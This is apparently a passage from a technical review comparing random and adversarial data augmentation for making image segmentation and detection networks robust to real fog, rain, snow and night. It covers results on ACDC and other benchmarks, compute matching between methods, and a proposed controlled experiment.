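Hammam and colleagues report a much larger gain for segmentation, from 37.4 to 53.6 mIoU on ACDC rain. Little of it can be confidently credited to augmentation, because the training set for this experiment included 300 ACDC images, while they describe the baseline as a clear-weather model. Sakaridis and colleagues had gained 9 points from 100 labelled ACDC images without augmentation. The augmented network also lost 8 points on clear Cityscapes images.

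### Wet roads help with roads

The rain simulator by Tijink and colleagues, called CascadeRS, concentrates on the ground. It uses one network to estimate distance and another to find the road and pavement, then adds four effects in order:

1. **Reflections.** It mirrors the scene above the road onto the road surface and blurs the result.
2. **Puddles.** It draws irregular patches from random noise, keeps those that lie on the ground, and fills them with rippled reflections.
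3. **Mist.** It applies the fog formula, with more fog for heavier rain, and adds a thin layer near the road.
4. **Streaks.** It draws ten layers of streaks, with longer and brighter ones close to the camera.

In a 77-person study, participants ranked these images as more realistic than those from three earlier simulators, including Cityscapes-Rain, which adds streaks and fog but leaves the road dry.

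Tijink and colleagues then trained the transformer SegFormer and the fast segmentation network GCNet on Cityscapes, with simulated rain in either 9% or 30% of the training images. They tested both on ACDC's images of real rain. Besides mIoU, they report frequency-weighted IoU, which weights each class by its number of pixels, so road counts far more than bicycles.

| Results in real rain | mIoU | Frequency-weighted IoU |
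|---|---|---|
| SegFormer, clear images only | 42.6 | 78.2 |
| SegFormer, 9% Cityscapes-Rain | 38.8 | 77.5 |
| SegFormer, 9% CascadeRS | 42.7 | 80.6 |
| SegFormer, 30% CascadeRS (average of five runs) | 42.2 | 80.0 |
| GCNet, clear images only | 35.5 | 72.4 |
| GCNet, 30% CascadeRS (one run) | 39.3 | 78.6 |

At 30%, the simulated rain raised SegFormer's IoU by 10.5 points for road, 13.0 for pavement and 6.7 for cars, but mIoU fell by 0.4. If mIoU averages the usual 19 classes, those three gains alone would have raised it by 1.6 points, so the other 16 classes must have lost about 2.4 points each on average. Rare classes such as bus and bicycle accounted for much of the loss and varied most between runs.

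A developer who mainly needs to know where the road is could reasonably accept that trade, but one who worries about cyclists could not. The largest relative gains from A-BDD's best rain-streak set were instead in walls, traffic lights, buses and motorcycles.

GCNet improved on both scores. Its gain of 3.8 points of mIoU is the largest in any of these rain experiments without real bad-weather images in training, but it comes from a single run and the network started from a low score. For both networks, the frequency-weighted score was slightly lower with the larger share of rainy images than with 9%, so 9% may be enough.

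The choice of simulator mattered more than the proportion of simulated images. The same small share of Cityscapes-Rain images lowered SegFormer's mIoU by 3.8 points, several times the standard deviation of 0.6 points across the CascadeRS runs. Both sets of images were generated randomly, without using the network's errors.

Tijink and colleagues also retrained an object detector and found no consistent gain on ACDC. They point out that the eight detection classes do not include road or pavement, the classes on which the segmentation networks had improved most.

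### Snow images helped with fog more than fog images did

Shapiro and colleagues tested the assumption behind most of these methods, that the way to prepare a model for fog is to add fog to its training images. Their credit-assignment experiment aimed to identify which training images were responsible for a gain. They trained an object detector on ACDC's clear images plus one kind of bad weather, then tested it on all four kinds. They did this first with real bad-weather photographs and then with images from their translation network, which did not include snow.

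| AP on ACDC, by images added | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fog | 44.60 | 31.86 | 21.76 | 39.78 |
| Real rain | 51.06 | 35.86 | 21.53 | 40.96 |
| Real night | 46.15 | 32.36 | 24.50 | 37.44 |
| Real snow | 51.35 | 34.18 | 21.78 | 44.48 |
| Generated fog | 46.45 | 32.13 | 20.34 | 37.38 |
| Generated rain | 47.15 | 31.85 | 21.79 | 38.15 |
| Generated night | 48.40 | 31.34 | 21.34 | 38.36 |

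Real snow images produced a fog score almost seven points higher than real fog images did. Even real night images, which are dark and usually clear, produced a higher fog score than the fog images. For rain, night and snow, the best score came from images of the same condition.

The objects in the pictures are a likely reason. Real bad-weather photographs add new streets, cars and people as well as new weather, and Shapiro and colleagues found that ACDC's fog images contain far fewer of the difficult objects than its clear and night images. If the fog images show few buses or cyclists, a detector can learn little from them about finding those objects, and its poor results on these rare classes lower the average AP.

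Segmentation results somewhat support this explanation. When Sakaridis and colleagues ran a similar experiment with DeepLabv3+, training on fog images gave the highest score on fog. A segmentation model learns from every pixel of a foggy image, even if the image contains few objects.

The generated images allow a cleaner comparison because they were all made from the same clear photographs and contain the same objects. No type of generated image gave the highest score on the condition it imitated. Training on generated night images gave the highest fog score, generated rain the highest night score, and generated fog the highest rain score. Many of these differences are below one point and could be due to chance. No detector was trained on clear images alone, so the table doesn't show whether any of the generated images helped.

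The name of a weather effect is therefore a poor guide to the conditions in which it will improve recognition. Training on simulated "fog" may mostly help the network cope with low contrast, which also occurs in rain and snow. Developers should test each effect in every condition. A broad random mixture of effects may work as well as a careful imitation of one kind of weather.

Real night and snow images are a partial exception. Night images beat the next best kind of image by 2.7 points at night, and snow images did so by 3.5 points in snow, so these conditions probably have features that other weather lacks. They may be more worth simulating than fog.

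### Gains by weather type

The table lists the gains on real photographs. The baselines differ in network, dataset and metric, so one-point gains in different rows are not equivalent.

| Weather | Augmentation | Test and score | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | One painted copy per image (Michaelis and colleagues) | BDD100K, AP | 27.6 | +0.4 |
| Rain | Hand-made weather (Shapiro and colleagues) | ACDC, mIoU | 78.7 | +0.9 |
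| Rain | Best rain-streak set, altered images only (Assion and colleagues) | ACDC, mIoU | 50.7 | +1.4 |
| Rain | Horizontal flips (Hammam and colleagues) | ZOD, AP | 22.1 | +1.2 |
| Rain | Three rain versions per image (Hammam and colleagues) | ZOD, AP | 22.1 | +1.8 |
| Rain | CascadeRS in 30% of images, SegFormer (Tijink and colleagues) | ACDC, mIoU | 42.6 | −0.4 |
| Rain | CascadeRS in 30% of images, GCNet (Tijink and colleagues) | ACDC, mIoU | 35.5 | +3.8 |
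| Snow | One painted copy per image (Michaelis and colleagues) | BDD100K, AP | 23.6 | +0.6 |
| Snow | Hand-made weather (Shapiro and colleagues) | ACDC, mIoU | 77.0 | +0.8 |
| Night | One painted copy per image (Michaelis and colleagues) | BDD100K, AP | 21.5 | +1.0 |
| Night | Hand-made weather (Shapiro and colleagues) | ACDC, mIoU | 57.8 | +2.8 |
| Fog | Hand-made weather (Shapiro and colleagues) | ACDC, mIoU | 83.5 | −0.2 |

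## Adversarial augmentation tested on real images

The clearest test of adversarial augmentation on real photographs is at night, the condition where hand-designed darkening had helped most. In *Similarity Min-Max*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) darkened daytime images to confuse a recognition network, then trained the network on them. Accuracy at night rose by more than 12 points, but the adversarial part contributed only about a tenth of the gain. There is much less evidence for real fog, rain and snow, and the most favourable result on street scenes comes from a different problem, applying networks trained on video-game images to photographs.

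### Worst-case darkening on real night photographs

The method of Luo and colleagues has two stages. In the first, a small network learns to darken images so that the recognition network's features change as much as possible. If $F(I)$ stands for the features of a daytime image and $D(I)$ for its darkened version, the darkening network minimizes their cosine similarity:

$$\frac{F(I)\cdot F(D(I))}{\|F(I)\|\,\|F(D(I))\|}$$

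Extra loss terms prevent the easy solution of an all-black image by keeping the brightness near a randomly drawn target and limiting changes in colour. The darkening also has to follow a smooth curve. The program applies $h(v) = \alpha v^2 + (1-\alpha)v$ to each pixel value eight times, with $\alpha$ chosen separately for each pixel. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.31.

In the second stage, the darkening network stays fixed while the recognition network trains on both versions of each image. In addition to the usual label loss, a second loss trains the features of the two versions to be similar.

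The darkening is therefore adversarial to the original daytime network and does not adapt as that network improves and its errors change. Luo and colleagues also tried updating the two networks in turn, which is closer to ordinary worst-case augmentation, but this reached 63.8% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for the two-stage version.

They trained ResNet-18 on 10,000 daytime photographs from CODaN, a dataset with ten classes, and tested it on 2,500 real night photographs. All the darkened versions in this table use the same second stage:

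| Training images | Accuracy at night (%) |
|---|---|
| Daytime only | 53.3 |
| With evenly lowered brightness | 58.0 |
| With a fixed gamma correction | 64.0 |
| With learned darkening, no adversarial term | 64.6 |
| With learned darkening and the adversarial term | 65.9 |

The fourth row is the closest to a random baseline, because its brightness levels still vary at random. Adding the adversarial term gained 1.3 points, or about 33 photographs. Without the loss that aligns the features, the gain was 0.8 points.

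A gamma correction, which Shapiro and colleagues also used in their night recipe, achieved most of the improvement without any search. Its score may be slightly inflated, because Luo and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the best result. Still, replacing uniform darkening with a gamma curve gained 6 points, several times as much as adding the adversarial term.

On street scenes, the full method raised the mIoU of a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes from 30.6 to 40.2 on Dark Zurich and from 34.3 to 44.9 on Nighttime Driving. These are large gains, but the comparison does not include random darkening. If the adversarial term contributes the same share of the gain as it did on CODaN, it accounts for only about one point on each test set. The test sets are also small, with 151 and 50 images respectively.

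CIConv, which uses colour-invariant edge detectors inside the network, reached 34.5 on Dark Zurich and 41.2 on Nighttime Driving. Some of the improvement at night therefore does not require darkened training images.

### AdvStyle changes six numbers per image

AdvStyle has a better random comparison, though not in bad weather. Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation*, describe an image's style by the mean and standard deviation of its red, green and blue channels. At each training step, the program does the following:

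1. It computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel and normalizes the image, $\bar{x} = (x-\mu)/\sigma$. The normalized image keeps the content of the scene.
2. It rebuilds the image from these parts, runs the segmentation network on it, and computes how the loss changes with each of the six numbers.
3. It moves the six numbers once in the direction that raises the loss, while the network's weights stay fixed:

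$$\mu^+ = \mu + \gamma\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu}, \qquad \sigma^+ = \sigma + \gamma\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \sigma}$$

4. It recomposes the image as $x^+ = \sigma^+\bar{x} + \mu^+$.
5. It trains the network on the original and the altered image, adding the two losses.

The step size $\gamma$ is 3. Zhong and colleagues found that taking several steps gave similar results to taking one.

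AdvStyle can produce an even haze by changing these six numbers. Suppose a channel has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40, and a haze of brightness 200 lets half the light through. Each value $v$ becomes $0.5v + 100$, so the mean rises to 150 and the standard deviation falls to 20. AdvStyle cannot produce fog that thickens with distance, headlights on a dark road or snow on the ground, because it transforms every pixel in a channel the same way.

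### Adversarial and random style changes on real streets

Zhong and colleagues trained a segmentation network on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and tested it on three collections of street photographs. They also trained it with three kinds of random style change. RandStyle adds random noise to the same six numbers, MixStyle blends the statistics of two images, and CrossStyle swaps them.

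| mIoU | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style change | 29.0 | 25.1 | 28.2 | 27.4 |
| RandStyle | 33.4 | 34.1 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| MixStyle | 35.5 | 32.4 | 35.9 | 34.6 |
| CrossStyle | 37.3 | 32.4 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| AdvStyle | 39.6 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 |

AdvStyle's average gain was 10.0 points. Random noise achieved 5.7 of those points, and choosing the change adversarially added the other 4.3. On BDD100K, random noise achieved nearly all of the gain. AdvStyle beat the best random method on each dataset by 2.4 points on Cityscapes, 1.4 on BDD100K and 1.1 on Mapillary.

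This is good evidence that selection can help on real photographs. The scores are averages over three runs, and Zhong and colleagues always used the last checkpoint rather than the one that did best on the test images.

AdvStyle uses more compute than RandStyle in this comparison, because it needs an extra forward and backward pass for each altered image. RandStyle's result also depends on the strength of its noise. AdvStyle worked best with step sizes between 1 and 10, and random noise presumably also works best within a certain range of strengths.

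Some of AdvStyle's gain overlaps with that of instance normalization, which also reduces the effect of colour and contrast. With a ResNet-50 backbone, AdvStyle gained 10.0 points on the ordinary network but only 4.2 on IBN-Net. With the larger ResNet-101, it gained about 6 points on both.

Results also depended on which changes an adversarial method could make to an image. AdvStyle changes a few global statistics to find hard images, while another method changes individual pixels. Without colour jittering or blur, AdvStyle averaged 35.3 mIoU on real street images and the pixel method averaged 27.5.

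These results are hard to apply to weather mainly because game images differ from photographs in their colours, textures and rendering. A global colour change may suit that difference much better than the difference between a clear street and a snowy one. Cityscapes shows only clear weather, and Zhong and colleagues report no separate scores for the few BDD100K images of bad weather or night.

### AdvBN makes a similar change inside the network

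Wu, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, had earlier applied the idea to a network's internal features. Their method, AdvBN (Adversarial Batch Normalization), takes the features $f$ of a batch of images after an early group of layers and changes each channel's mean and spread:

$$f' = \delta_\sigma\,\big(f - \mu(f)\big) + \delta_\mu\,\mu(f)$$

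Nothing changes when both multipliers equal 1. On ImageNet, the program takes six steps of 0.2 in the direction that raises the loss. It keeps the multipliers between −0.1 and 2.1, so a channel's variation can roughly double or disappear. All images in the batch share the same multipliers, so the search finds a change that is hard for the batch as a whole.

The later layers then train on the clean and altered features together. As in AdvProp, each kind has its own batch normalization.

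Fine-tuning ResNet-50 with AutoAugment gave a mean corruption error of 72.1 on ImageNet-C, and adding AdvBN lowered it to 68.6. On ImageNet photographs with Instagram filters, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.1%. The tests on photographs do not include real bad weather.

Wu and colleagues tested AdvBN on weather in computer-rendered street scenes. Their comparison included MoEx, which renormalizes features with statistics from other images and does not search for the hardest change. They trained one set of networks on city scenes in spring and another on highway scenes at dawn, then tested each set on the same kind of road in other conditions.

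| mIoU on rendered scenes | Fog | Night | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, standard training | 49.5 | 49.7 | 48.2 |
| City, MoEx | 53.2 | 51.8 | 49.0 |
| City, AdvBN | 55.1 | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Highway, standard training | 55.5 | 53.1 | 49.2 |
| Highway, MoEx | 57.2 | 57.0 | 51.1 |
| Highway, AdvBN | 57.2 | 56.4 | 53.2 |

AdvBN clearly outperformed MoEx in the city and in the highway winter scenes, but on the highway it tied with MoEx in fog and did slightly worse at night. The networks had the same number of weight updates, although AdvBN's search needed extra computation. As with the snow and rain added to traffic signs, the benefit of adversarial selection varied with the condition.

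### Fog, rain and snow on ACDC

*Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation* (2024) is more directly relevant to the question. Its method is related to worst-case augmentation in that it uses the model's sensitivity to different alterations to guide the choice of training images, but it does not search for the single hardest image. On ACDC, it scored higher than every method it was compared with in fog, rain and snow. At night, it beat the baseline but not AutoAugment, whose policy is fixed before training. The paper suggests sampling more low-light alterations to improve the night result.

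This is encouraging for methods that respond to the model's weaknesses, but AutoAugment has its own list of operations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the guidance.

### Random augmentation leads on the detection benchmark

Recent gains on Wu and Deng's detection benchmark, which has mostly synthetic fog and rendered rain, have come from methods that choose augmentations at random. One such method, UICL, alters each image with one randomly selected operation (Zhang, Yuan and Cheng, 2026, *Unified Interaction Consistency Learning for Single-Source Domain-Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene*). It then trains the detector to make consistent predictions on the original and altered images, and exchanges candidate boxes between them.

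| AP | Daytime fog | Dusk rain | Clear night | Night rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 31.9 | 26.6 | 33.5 | 14.5 |
| UICL | 40.1 | 42.2 | 45.2 | 27.4 |

On the unaltered clear-night photographs, the gain was 11.7 points, which includes the effects of the consistency losses and box exchange as well as the random alterations. An adversarial method that reports a large gain over plain Faster R-CNN would still have to beat this random method to show that adversarial selection helps. The choice of detector also affects the results, and *GIFT* reached 49.9 in night rain with a transformer-based one.

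At least one adversarial method exists for this task: AdvSP, which learns how to alter the frequency content of images or features. *Rethinking Feature Perturbation in Single-Source Domain Generalization* (Benelmostafa and Baroud, 2026) describes AdvSP but does not include it in its experiments, which use images of power-line insulators to compare nine ways of changing a detector's features during training. The weather sets appear to be foggy, rainy and snowy versions of the clear dataset, so they are probably not real bad-weather photographs.

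| AP at 0.5 overlap | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 45.4 | 52.5 | 43.3 |
| AmpMix (random) | 45.4 | 53.4 | 46.3 |
| UniFreqSDG (learned) | 38.7 | 54.2 | 44.4 |
| CCFP (learned) | 38.6 | 45.8 | 42.6 |

Seven of the nine methods, including both learned ones, had a lower average in bad weather than standard training. Learned methods do not necessarily choose the change with the highest loss, so this is only indirect evidence about worst-case selection. The results show that a more elaborate way of choosing changes can do worse than a random one, and that a method can help in rain but hurt in fog.

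### Real weather photographs for classification

For *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) collected internet photographs of everyday objects that differ from the training images in one main respect, such as weather, texture or background. ResNet-50's accuracy was 85.2% on ordinary test images and 16 points lower in unusual weather, the largest drop for any of these differences. In their tests, existing ways of improving robustness had only marginal effects.

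An extended version, *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), reports that AugMix improved classification the most overall and that random style transfer helped object detection more than adversarial training did. Both results favour random augmentation, but they are averages over several kinds of change, and standard adversarial training searches over pixel noise. They therefore do not rule out a benefit from searching over fog or snow.

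The weather labels are also imperfect. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that a classifier was more accurate on generated images of similar weather than on these photographs, even as the weather effects grew stronger. This suggests that the real photographs are difficult for other reasons too.

### AugMax has no known test in real bad weather

Searches for AugMax by name found no test of it on photographs of real fog, rain, snow or night, so its scores support claims only about synthetic corruptions. Its small lead over AugMix on ImageNet-C could disappear or grow in real fog.

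The gap in the evidence may have a practical cause. AugMax trains on rotated and shifted copies of images, which works when each image has a single label, but the copies no longer line up with the pixel labels of ACDC and Dark Zurich. *OOD-CV-v2* notes that even AugMix cannot be applied directly to object detection.

CODaN avoids this problem because it is a classification dataset. Researchers could train AugMix and AugMax on its daytime images, with the same normalization layers and losses, and compare them on its 2,500 night photographs. If AugMax's worst-case search gave the same 0.93-point advantage as on CIFAR-10-C, AugMax would classify about 23 more photographs correctly, so the experiment would need several training runs per method. OOD-CV has only about 500 weather photographs, so the same advantage there would mean about five more correct.

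## Matching compute, diversity and training recipe

If AugMax beat AugMix on CODaN's night photographs, that alone would not be evidence for worst-case selection. AugMax also takes longer to train, trains on a harder mix of images and, as published, uses different normalization layers. Each difference can raise accuracy by itself, and published experiments give some idea of how much.

### How much longer AugMax takes

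Wang and colleagues timed four training methods with ResNet-18 on ImageNet, using one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. The last column shows how many epochs each method could complete in the time AugMax needs for 90.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Time relative to AugMix | Epochs in equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,669 | 0.74 | 178 |
| AugMix | 3,622 | 1.00 | 131 |
| AugMax | 5,264 | 1.45 | 90 |
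| Adversarial pixel noise | 37,162 | 10.26 | 13 |

AugMix could therefore train for 45% more epochs in the same time, but both methods train for 90 epochs in the published comparison. Some of AugMax's 0.43-point lead on ImageNet-C may come from its longer training time.

Training with AugMax took only 1.45 times as long as with AugMix, even though its search can run for up to five steps. Both methods train on three versions of each photograph, because AugMax's consistency loss, though written $L_c(x, x^*)$, also includes an ordinary AugMix image. This requires three forward and three backward passes through the network. AugMax's search adds about three passes if it stops after one step and about eleven if it runs in full, so training should take between 1.5 and 2.8 times as long as with AugMix. The measured ratio is close to the low end of that range, which suggests that most searches stop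 early.

The timings also include loading and altering the images, which can obscure how much time the passes through the network add. AugMix runs three times as many images through the network as standard training but took only 1.36 times as long. Modas and colleagues found that AugMix took 1.20 times as long as standard training, while Siedel and colleagues measured 2.1 to 2.7 times for NoisyMix, which also trains on three versions of each image. Researchers who want to match compute have to time both methods on the same machine.

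### The cost of each kind of search

Ignoring the consistency loss, the cost per photograph depends on the number of random copies $M$, the number of draws $k$ or the number of gradient steps $T$:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Setting that uses eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, $M$ copies | $M$ | $M$ | $M = 4$ |
| Worst-of-k | $k$ | 1 | $k = 7$ |
| Gradient search | $T+1$ | $T+1$ | $T = 3$ |

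Worst-of-k takes little compute for the number of images it examines because only the hardest one needs a backward pass. A ten-step gradient search uses 22 passes, and random augmentation could train on eleven altered copies with the same number.

These counts cover only the classifier. *From Snow to Rain* used a tiny classifier and a much larger weather generator, so training with one random draw from the generator took longer than training with ten steps of adversarial pixel noise. MAT took longer still because each of its ten steps also goes through the generator. Every method trained for 100 epochs, so MAT's four-point lead over MDA in rain came with much more compute.

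### What longer random training gains

Strong random augmentation keeps producing new images, which can make longer training worthwhile. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) reports that such augmentation flattens the learning curve. To measure the benefit of longer training, Siedel and colleagues doubled the training time for two methods that do not search for hard images, NoisyMix and the best version of their own method on each dataset.

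| Corruption accuracy (%) | 300 epochs | 600 epochs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, NoisyMix | 92.35 | 92.80 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10-C, their method | 92.41 | 93.54 | 1.13 |
| CIFAR-100-C, NoisyMix | 72.36 | 72.78 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100-C, their method | 73.04 | 74.90 | 1.86 |
| TinyImageNet-C, NoisyMix | 40.85 | 41.31 | 0.46 |
| TinyImageNet-C, their method | 49.26 | 50.15 | 0.89 |

NoisyMix includes AugMix, so it is the better guide to how AugMix would respond to longer training. Doubling NoisyMix's training time gained about half as much on CIFAR-10-C as the 0.93 points from AugMax's search, and matching AugMax's compute would give AugMix only 45% more epochs. Extra training time therefore probably explains a small part of AugMax's lead on CIFAR-10-C. It could explain more of the 0.43-point lead on ImageNet-C, though the table has no results for full-size photographs.

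### Several random copies per image

A random method can also spend extra compute on several alterations of each photograph in the same batch. It then minimizes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell\big(G(x,\delta_i),\, y;\, w\big)$$

with each $\delta_i$ drawn at random. In *Augment your batch* (2019), a batch of $B$ photographs grows to $M \times B$ images, while the number of weight updates per epoch stays the same. *MultiGrain* (2019) keeps the batch size fixed and fills it with copies of fewer photographs, so an update costs no more than before.

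In *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021) compared training with one and with several randomly flipped and cropped copies of each photograph in a batch. On CIFAR-100, with batches of 1,024 images and the same number of updates, accuracy was 72.1% with one copy and 73.7% with four. On ImageNet, with batches of 4,096, the best accuracy was 77.3% with one copy and 78.6% with eight. The eight-copy ImageNet networks processed twice as many images in total as the one-copy networks, but the 1.6-point gain on CIFAR-100 required no extra compute.

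Fort and colleagues attribute the gain to changes in two sources of noise in the weight updates. Using several copies of each photograph reduces the noise from the random alterations, and they found that this noise harms accuracy. In a batch of fixed size, it also leaves room for fewer different photographs, which increases a second kind of noise that they conclude is beneficial. They retuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each number of copies. Without retuning, a comparison favours whichever method suits the original settings. With small batches, training with many copies usually took more updates to reach its best accuracy.

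These are accuracies on clean images, as are those in the most direct compute-matched test of an adversarial method. Adversarial AutoAugment trains on eight copies of each image, so Müller and Hutter gave TrivialAugment eight copies too and followed the same training setup:

| Accuracy (%) | TrivialAugment, one copy | TrivialAugment, eight copies | Adversarial AutoAugment, eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
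| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 97.46 | 98.04 | 98.10 |
| CIFAR-10, Shake-Shake | 98.21 | 98.12 | 98.15 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 84.33 | 84.62 | 84.51 |
| CIFAR-100, Shake-Shake | 86.19 | 86.02 | 85.90 |

With equal numbers of copies, the random and adversarial methods differed by at most 0.12 points. The one-copy runs used a different setup, so the first column is only a rough baseline. The eight-copy test covered only CIFAR, so it doesn't refute the controller's 1.08-point lead over random policies on ImageNet, where both also used eight copies.

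Zhang and colleagues tried 2 to 32 copies with their controller on CIFAR-10 and found little improvement beyond eight. In the earlier house-number experiment, extra random draws from a weather generator did not help at all. Researchers should therefore give the random method either more copies or more epochs, whichever works better.

### Giving each method the same alterations

The set of allowed augmentations can matter far more than the rule for selecting among them. Calian and colleagues ran AdA's adversarial search the same way through four image networks. The error on CIFAR-10-C was 15.5% with EDSR, 23.1% with U-Net, 26.8% with VQ-VAE and 29.2% with CAE, compared with 29.4% for training without any of them. VQ-VAE and CAE discard fine detail, which badly distorts 32-pixel images.

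Both methods therefore need the same operations, limits on strength, and ordinary flips and crops, and should alter the same share of the images. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) retested five augmentation methods that earlier papers had combined with flips and rotations. These methods improved robustness to adversarial pixel noise only in that combination and reduced it when used alone. The share of altered images also significantly affected robustness, contrary to earlier work.

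Even when worst-case and random augmentation have identical limits, the worst-case search changes how often each setting appears. For example, it may choose dense fog more often, but random augmentation could also sample dense fog more often.

A shuffled control would separate these effects. It records the settings the search picks for each batch, then trains a new network on the same batches with those settings reassigned to different images. The new network trains on the same mix of fog, rain and darkness, changing in the same way over time, but no image receives the alteration chosen for it. If the search still does better, matching the alteration to the image must have helped.

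### Measuring what the search selects

The simplest measure of diversity is a count of the operations and strengths that appear in training. If setting $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the selections, their entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

and $2^H$ is the effective number of settings. Five equally common strengths give an effective number of five, and a search that always picks the same one gives one. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues mention entropy as an alternative to their loss-based measure of diversity.

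On this measure, the exhaustive search by Blaas and colleagues lost only some of the variety in operations, but at least half of the variety in strength. Three of the 15 operations made up more than half of the selections, so the effective number of operations was at most 12. The top strength level made up 77% of the selections, so the effective number of strengths was at most 2.4 out of five.

Counting settings can overstate diversity, since heavy haze and low contrast may look nearly the same. Researchers can also measure how far apart the selected versions of each image lie in the feature space of a separate, fixed network. The network being trained is poorly suited to this because its responses depend on both how diverse the images are and how hard they are. For example, *DivAug* (2021) proposes a variance-based measure of diversity and finds that accuracy gains generally rise with it.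 But images that score high on this measure are also harder to predict consistently, which raises the training loss.

### Other differences between training recipes

Each row of this checklist gives something that the methods should share, with one example of how much it can matter:

| What should match | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Normalization layers | Adding instance normalization to AugMax raised CIFAR-100-C accuracy by 1.3 points (Wang and colleagues) |
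| Consistency loss | Raising its weight from 1 to 10 raised AugMax's CIFAR-10-C accuracy by 1.8 points (Wang and colleagues) |
| Backbone | AugMax's lead over AugMix on CIFAR-10-C was 0.9 points with ResNet-18 and 3.0 with ResNeXt-29 (Wang and colleagues) |
| Pretraining data | Random augmentation gained 12.8 points on TinyImageNet-C with a ResNeXt trained from scratch, but 3 points with a pretrained vision transformer (Siedel and colleagues) |
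| Tuning on the test weather | Changing the severity of the training weather raised MAT's accuracy in the heaviest rain by 7.4 points (*From Snow to Rain*) |
| Number of seeds | AugMix with DuBIN had a standard deviation of 0.35 points on CIFAR-10-C over three seeds (Wang and colleagues) |

With a consistency loss weight of 1, AugMax scored 88.89% on CIFAR-10-C, slightly below ordinary AugMix at 89.01%. Doubling the maximum number of search steps from five to ten gained 0.18 points, a tenth of the gain from a better loss weight. Continuing the search until it found three misclassifications instead of one lowered accuracy by 0.46 points.

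The measured benefit of the search also depends on normalization. AugMax's 0.93-point lead with DuBIN has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.7 points, based on the spread across three seeds. When both methods used separate batch normalization without instance normalization, the lead was 0.49 points and not statistically significant.

The pretraining example is less controlled because the two networks also differ in architecture. The transformer was pretrained on ImageNet, the source of TinyImageNet's classes, and scored 54.6% on the corrupted images before any special augmentation. A method that beats another by several points on a small network trained from scratch may have little room to improve such a model.

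Reporting rules can add to the differences. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs for most comparisons. With a standard deviation of 0.35 points, the best of three is on average about 0.3 points above the mean, so it is not comparable with another method's average. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) follows better practice in several respects. It searches over the main settings of every method, generally leaves out training operations that resemble the test corruptions, and reports the last network from each run instead of the best one.

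### An experiment that could settle the question

For a decisive test, researchers could train segmentation networks on Cityscapes and test them on ACDC. All methods would share one set of adjustable effects: fog that thickens with distance, rain streaks, falling snow and a darkening curve. None of these moves the objects, so the pixel labels remain valid. The researchers would fix each effect's maximum strength in advance, at a level where people can still recognize the objects.

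The experiment needs five arms:

1. **Short random training** uses one random alteration per photograph.
2. **Compute-matched random training** has the same budget as the searches and spends it on more copies or more epochs.
3. **Worst-of-k** keeps the hardest of seven draws for each image.
4. **Gradient search** takes three steps from a random starting point.
5. **The shuffled control** reuses the gradient search's settings on different images. A second version should do the same for worst-of-k.

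Worst-of-seven, a three-step search and four random copies each use eight passes per photograph, counting forward and backward passes together. Backward passes usually take longer, so the researchers should adjust the number of epochs until the methods have equal measured training times, including the time spent generating weather. The short random arm and the shuffled controls can use less compute because they are included to explain a difference in results, not as candidates for the best method.

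All arms should have the same network, normalization, loss, pretraining and number of tuning runs. The tuning runs should be scored on held-out Cityscapes images with simulated weather from different software. These scores are an imperfect guide to performance in real weather, but using them keeps ACDC's bad-weather images out of every decision. The researchers should report the last checkpoint, with separate scores for fog, rain, snow and night, and also score ACDC's clear images to see whether a method has merely adapted the network to a different camera. Repeating the experiment with a foundation model would show whether any advantage survives large-scale pretraining.

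Five seeds per arm are a minimum. In the earlier wet-road experiment, mIoU had a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs. At that level, five seeds per arm give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.9 points around the measured difference, and about a dozen would narrow it to ±0.5. Testing in four weather conditions also calls for a stricter significance threshold.

Worst-case selection would have strong support if both searches beat compute-matched random training and their shuffled controls in at least three of the four conditions. If a search beat random training but tied with its shuffled control, the benefit would come from the mix of alterations, which a developer could copy without searching. If the searches beat only the short random-training arm, extra compute would be the likely explanation.

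If worst-case augmentation beat random augmentation in simulated weather but not on ACDC, that would mean the search had found weaknesses specific to the simulator. If it did better at night but not in fog, it would make sense to use it for night driving, provided that a repeat with other night photographs gave the same result.
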